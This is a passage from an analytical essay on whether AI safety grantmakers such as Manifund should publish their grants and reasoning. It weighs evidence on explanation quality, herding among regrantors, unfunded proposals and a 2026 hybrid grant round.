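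This is weak evidence of flattery, because people naturally praise what they have just decided to fund, and most of the excerpts end before a writer would get to the drawbacks. Some full write-ups do contain doubts, such as Adam Gleave's about SaferAI's inexperienced leaders, but these are doubts a regrantor could comfortably raise with the grantee directly. A regrantor who suspected dishonesty would be much less likely to say so in a public comment, and could decline to fund the project without explanation.

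Regrantors have also made unconventional grants despite the publicity. In the same cycle they gave $100,000 to a feature film about humanity gradually losing control to AI, $10,000 to an AI safety musical and just over $1,000 to an experiment on reducing the need for sleep. Outsiders can't see whether they avoided even stranger projects because they did not want to defend them.

A funder that decides in private can write a frank assessment for colleagues and a separate explanation for the public. Open Philanthropy's programme officers originally wrote one text for both audiences, but by 2016 they no longer had to write the public version. Karnofsky said the aim was to save the officers' time, but the change would also have removed a reason to be tactful. Readers lost out, because the public explanation no longer had a use inside the organisation and became extra work, and Coefficient Giving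 eventually stopped producing even the short summaries.

Grantees who depend on a funder's money have reason to hold back in private meetings as well as in public. Open Philanthropy acknowledged in *Managing funder grantee dynamics responsibly* that it got little pushback by default and might be making mistakes that others could have pointed out.

### Who takes the sensitive grants

Manifund has never claimed that every grant is suitable for publication. For sensitive projects, it recommended the LTFF, SFF and Open Philanthropy, all closed funders. Chen also said there was little need to worry about his policy because other funders existed and Manifund was only a small one.

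Manifund's public process depends on other funders accepting confidential applications. Someone who lives under a hostile government, or who needs money for mental health care, loses little from Manifund's rule as long as another funder will consider the application in confidence. If every funder adopted the rule, that person could not apply privately anywhere. Some advocates of more public funding accept the need for private funders. Manifund's *Find funding fast* quotes the organisers of a new $1m public grant round in 2026, who called the large private funds "the most effective way to support AI safety" and thought a public approach would be particularly useful for smaller grants.

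A public funder could also make its own exceptions. In the meeting with EA Funds, Chen said that Manifund had no way of handling private grants but could plausibly build one. He and Caleb Parikh of EA Funds thought the programming would take less than five days. According to Manifund's published notes, it had usually charged 5% to process a public grant, and Chen suggested about 30% for a private one, or perhaps 10% for a public grant with the applicant's name removed. EA Funds' private grants averaged $40,000, so at 30% the fee on an average grant would have been $12,000 instead of $2,000.

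Parikh thought a 30% fee for private grants was very high, and Chen said he could be convinced it was. But even at 30%, if one grant in ten were private and all grants were the same size, the average fee would rise only from 5% to 7.5%. A funder could spread that cost across all its grants and handle the sensitive applications it now sends elsewhere.

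## Where the two sides part and what the record shows

Supporters of publishing expect regrantors' reasoning and open comments to inform people and improve decisions. Critics expect publishing to lead regrantors to copy one another, and they doubt that a public list of unfunded proposals helps anyone. Manifund's record since 2023 provides evidence on each of these points. In July 2026, a related grant round kept part of its process private as a trial.

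### How much the published reasons explain

When it announced its 2025 regrantors, Manifund claimed that its regrants came with more detail per grant than those of any other AI safety grantmaker. Its dashboard of regrants allows a rough check. The dashboard lists 25 contributions, totaling $1.11m, to the eight largest projects of the 2025 cycle. Nineteen of these, making up about 94% of the money, include an excerpt of the regrantor's reasons, and every project has one from its largest backer. The regrantors behind the other six contributions, which total about $65,000, may have explained their reasons in comments elsewhere on the project pages.

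The largest projects probably give too favorable a picture of how much reasoning Manifund's regrantors publish, because they account for only 32 of the cycle's 146 grants. The other 114 averaged less than $8,000, and a regrantor has little reason to write at length about a $600 top-up for a conference trip. Three of the six missing excerpts belong to Ryan Kidd, who made 38 grants in the cycle, more than anyone else.

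An excerpt also counts as a reason even if it explains little. Richard Ngo gave $100,000 to Apart Research, which helps newcomers from around the world publish AI safety research, and explained the grant in one sentence. He thought hands-on experimentation was probably the best form of AI safety outreach and that Apart had "executed on it really well". He didn't say what convinced him of that, why he chose $100,000 or what could go wrong. Gavin Leech gave the same project $5,000 and wrote more. He compared Apart with four other programmes for newcomers and noted that three of them also struggled to get money from institutions.

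Gavriel Kleinwaks gave readers much more to check in 2023, when she explained a $41,700 biosecurity grant. According to passages quoted in Manifund's annual review, the recipients wanted to submit a proposal to the British government by October. Kleinwaks thought the proposal had a good chance of winning official support for the work at low cost. The deadline suited a fast funder, and her $50,000 budget could cover the whole request. Readers could later check whether the recipients had met the deadline and what the government did.

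Manifund's claim is still probably true of a typical grant, partly because other funders had cut back on public explanations. The Long-Term Future Fund's *December 2021* report still described explaining decisions in public as valuable, but predicted that most explanations would be limited to one sentence because managers were short of time. Manifund spreads the work among more people, with fourteen regrantors making the 146 grants in the 2025 cycle. Kidd's missing excerpts suggest that time still runs short when one person makes many grants.

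Word counts can't show whether an explanation informs anyone. A better test would be to take a random sample of explanations from several funders, remove the funders' names, and ask readers to identify each grant's main risk and a result that would count as failure. Readers could probably do this for Kleinwaks's grant but would struggle with Ngo's.

### Discussion and herding

Joel Becker sometimes made small regrants to signal interest in a project, hoping to help break the stalemate in which every funder waits for another to go first. He was the first donor to nearly all the projects he backed in 2023, and most later received substantial funding from others. Becker took this as evidence that his peers valued his judgement, and it eased his early self-doubt.

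A signal grant is meant to attract other donors, so their arrival is not independent evidence that the project was good. They may have found Becker's reasons convincing or simply followed him. The clearest exception was ChinaTalk, which covers China and AI. Becker gave it $17,550, more than he gave any other project, but other funders did not follow.

One reader of his reflections on regranting complained about people putting in $1,000 or $2,000 for "signal boosting" and hoping that someone else would pay the rest. The reader, who felt able to give away more than $500,000 a year, argued that regrantors with larger budgets could fund a project completely. Austin Chen agreed that budgets were too small, and pointed out that many regrantors wrote that they would have given more if they could. Becker doubted that the others had enough good grants to make. If Chen and the reader are right, some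 of what looks like herding is just several people with small budgets sharing the cost of a project.

The 2025 cycle has other examples of regrantors giving identical amounts to the same recipient. In May 2025, three regrantors gave $5,000 each to the team behind AI 2027, a forecast of rapid AI progress. In March 2026, four gave $10,000 each to Transluce for work on democratic oversight of AI. The dates and amounts are consistent with the regrantors agreeing to split a sum, reaching the same view separately or copying whoever went first.

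Becker also deferred to others before they had acted. He left some projects that excited him to people who could evaluate them more easily, and grantmakers with more expertise funded all of them. Deferring like this makes sense if the expert does look at the project, but the project may go unevaluated if everyone assumes that someone else will look.

There was also less discussion among the regrantors than either side might assume. It tapered off after the regranting programme's first couple of months, and regrantors with large budgets participated less than those with small ones. Manifund thought it had done only slightly better than other funders at giving grantees feedback. Regrantors usually had little further contact with grantees after making a grant.

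Publishing a list of grants, even without the reasons for them, may change a decision. SFF announced its 2026 recommendations on 30 September and withdrew one of them three days later. According to Manifund, SFF said it had learned of objectionable public statements by the recipient after the announcement. If the announcement led someone to point out those statements, publishing names and amounts was enough to change the decision.

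The best experiments on publicity and judgement come from scientific peer review. Susan van Rooyen and colleagues ran two randomised trials at the BMJ, a British medical journal. In the first, published in 1999, they assigned reviewers either to reveal their names to a paper's authors or to stay anonymous. Editors and authors rated the reviews on a five-point scale. Signed reviews averaged 3.09 and anonymous ones 3.06, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, 35% of the reviewers asked to sign declined to review, compared with 23% of the others.

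The second trial, published in 2010, tested the effect of posting reviews online. BMJ reviewers already signed their reports to authors, and the researchers told a random group that their signed reports might also appear on the journal's website. Across 471 papers, this made no significant difference to the quality of the reports, but reviewers in that group spent an average of 25 minutes longer on each one. Of the 1,039 reviewers the journal approached, 55% declined to take part, which the researchers linked to the prospect of publication.

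These results count against strong claims on both sides, since publicity made the reviews neither noticeably better nor noticeably worse. They also suggest that publicity takes extra time and deters some people. The results apply only partly to Manifund, because a reviewer advises an editor about a finished paper, while a regrantor spends money on a plan. Regrantors also know the rule when they volunteer, so anyone it deters has already dropped out. The trials provide almost no evidence about herding, because they compared individual reviews, not what reviewers did after reading one another's opinions.

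To tell herding from agreement, a funder would need to record each regrantor's opinion before and after they see the others' views, then compare both opinions with how the project turned out. That comparison is difficult because the benefits of AI safety work are hard to measure. *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions* suggests a substitute that fits most AI safety proposals, which is to have forecasters predict whether, by the end of 2028, a named outsider will take a costly and publicly documented action that relies on the project's work. A funder could collect these forecasts before and after a discussion and see which were more accurate. But outsiders may also rely on a project because famous people backed it, in which case the funder would mistake successful herding for good judgement.

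### What an unfunded proposal tells a donor

In a review of AI safety funders, the commenter plex complained that Manifund didn't make clear to applicants how hard it was to get funded. Chen asked whether Manifund was really overpromising, or whether Open Philanthropy and SFF just didn't show the applications they hadn't funded. He thought the bar for a significant grant was about the same, and that Manifund's homepage gave a fair idea of the odds.

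plex then scrolled through the open proposals and estimated that about two-thirds had no funding. About half of the rest had only part of what they asked for, in some cases a trivial amount. This was better than plex had expected, and plex softened the criticism. But plex still saw an important difference. At other funds, someone with the power to fund an application evaluates it. On Manifund, there was a good chance that nobody with a budget would. plex suggested publishing the success rate and explaining on the application page how proposals reach people with money.

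Chen conceded that regrantors were less active than he would like, and said that they made many of their grants in the last months of the year. plex replied that applicants couldn't foresee this rise in their chances. Someone who posts a proposal in spring may take months of silence as a judgement on the project, when the regrantors just haven't spent their budgets yet.

Closed funders can still publish their acceptance rates even though, as Chen said, they hide individual rejections. Coefficient Giving's *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Careers RFP* (2026) reports that a call for organisations that help people into high-impact careers drew 474 applications. Of these, 111 reached a second stage and 28, about 6% of the total, won grants. Other Coefficient funds expected to support up to 16 more. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports a similar rate for Scott Alexander's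 grants programme, which funded 42 of 654 applications. By plex's count, about a third of Manifund's open proposals had at least some money, but that figure isn't directly comparable because it includes proposals that received only a token donation.

Even a definite refusal may be weak evidence about a project's quality. Alexander told the 612 unsuccessful applicants that many of them had great ideas, but that the programme couldn't evaluate them deeply enough, had a complicated conflict of interest or didn't have enough money. A donor looking at an unfunded proposal on Manifund knows even less, because the proposal may never have been refused.

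This uncertainty makes it hard for donors to judge *adverse selection*, the risk that better-informed funders have already turned down a project that is still seeking money, for good reasons they did not share. How much a donor can infer from a project's lack of funding depends on how many proposals regrantors read. Suppose, as an invented example, that half of all proposals are good, and that a regrantor funds half of the good proposals they read and a tenth of the weak ones. If the regrantor reads every proposal, an unfunded one has a 36% chance of being good. If they read only one in five, the chance is 48%, barely below the 50% a donor would assume without knowing whether the proposal had been funded.

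So the donor should worry more about an unfunded project if regrantors read many proposals, but the site doesn't show how many they read or which applicants closed funders have refused. If a grantmaker elsewhere found serious problems with an applicant and kept quiet for the reasons Linch gave, such as a source who spoke in confidence, the proposal would look the same as one that nobody had opened.

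Published reasons help when a regrantor explains why others passed on a project. Neel Nanda gave $60,000 to a blogging fellowship run by the magazine Asterisk and wrote that existing funding had missed it, so "there's not adverse selection in funding this". When Thomas Larsen and Lauren Mangla gave to Lightcone Infrastructure, both mentioned that it had trouble raising money from the usual sources. Later donors can weigh these explanations before assuming that earlier funders found a flaw. But regrantors only have to explain the projects they fund, and donors need more help judging the projects that regrantors don't fund.

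Manifund could ask regrantors to record that they had read a proposal and choose a short reason for passing, such as "no budget left", "outside my field" or "not convinced". This would take seconds and spare the applicant a written criticism. A well-known regrantor's "not convinced" could still discourage other funders, so Manifund might publish only the number of readers and show the reasons to donors on request. It could then check how often the projects that regrantors had read and passed over got funding elsewhere and did well.

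### A public round with private reviews

The organisers of grantmaking.ai, a public database of AI safety projects seeking funding, tried a mixture of the two approaches in the summer of 2026. They opened the site with a $1m grant round, paid for by Anton Makiievskyi, who had earlier questioned Neuronpedia's developer on Manifund. Matt Brooks and Melissa Samworth built the site, Chen advised them, and Manifund handled the payments.

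*$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* (Brooks, 2026) announced grants of $5,000 to $50,000 per project. Applications were mostly public, but applicants could keep certain sensitive details private. Anyone could comment, and the organisers set aside $100,000 for the best commenters to give away as regrantors. The three official reviewers, Kidd, Leech and Marcus Abramovitch, were all Manifund regrantors. They and other funders could also write private comments, which donors could ask to see. Grantees had to post public progress updates every quarter, according to Manifund's *grantmaking.ai* page.

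This design addresses several of the objections to full publicity. A reviewer can warn other donors about an applicant without posting the warning publicly, and the prize gives people a reason to keep commenting. The design may do less for applicants who fear an employer will find them, because Brooks did not say whether applicants could withhold their names.

While the round was under way, a commenter, Ethan Cole, worried that reviewers would herd by anchoring on the first few comments or on recognisable names. He suggested collecting their initial views privately and comparing them with what they thought after reading the discussion. Brooks agreed, and replied that the team had considered hiding the reviewers' private reviews and scores from one another but had decided against it for this round. Keeping the reviews from the public protected applicants and reviewers, but it didn't make the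 reviews independent, because reviewers could still see one another's opinions.

The round drew 581 applications. The organisers gave the full $1m to 33 of them, or just under 6%, at an average of $30,303, according to Manifund. The commenters' $100,000 therefore either went to some of the same projects or came on top of the $1m. Reviewers endorsed 91 applications, and 143 were screened out. If all 33 winners had an endorsement, 58 other endorsed projects went without a grant. A later donor who can see the endorsements could start with those 58, which is a real improvement on Manifund, where unfunded proposals carry no such signal. Assuming no overlap, the other 347 applications had neither an endorsement nor a clear rejection, and a donor would find them as hard to interpret as an unfunded proposal on Manifund.

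If the reviewers had split the 438 applications that passed screening equally, each would have had 146 to assess in about a month. At that pace, they were never likely to write careful reasons, public or private, for every decision.

Early in the round, Makiievskyi wrote that there seemed to be more money available than great applicants. That looks doubtful, at least for this round, because 58 endorsed projects apparently missed out on funding. However, an endorsement may not have meant that a reviewer wanted to fund the project.

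Other mixtures of public and private discussion are possible. In 2026, SFF invited nine outside organisations to give private opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants whose likely benefits and harms were in dispute. The organisations, four of which SFF has named, could give a positive or negative opinion or abstain, but had no power over the decision. Private consultation brings in the well-informed criticism that Holden Karnofsky valued without exposing applicants to a public argument, but outsiders can't tell whether the advice changed anything. A commenter on the Long-Term Future Fund's plans once proposed nearly the reverse, a channel where only grantmakers could post but anyone could read. That would let the public follow the reasoning while keeping out hostile comments, although grantmakers would still be writing for an audience.

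Neither the grantmaking.ai round nor SFF's panel had a comparison group, so their results can't show whether a mixture leads to better grants. A future round could provide one by randomly assigning half the applications to reviewers who see neither the public comments nor one another's scores, and following both halves for a few years. It could also let applicants choose between a public page and a confidential one, with the same reviewers and the same chance of a grant. The share who chose confidentiality would give the first direct estimate of how many people a public page puts off. In a retrospective published on 14 August 2026, the organisers mentioned "many ideas for the future" but said their plans would take time to finalise. By 1 November they had not announced a second round.
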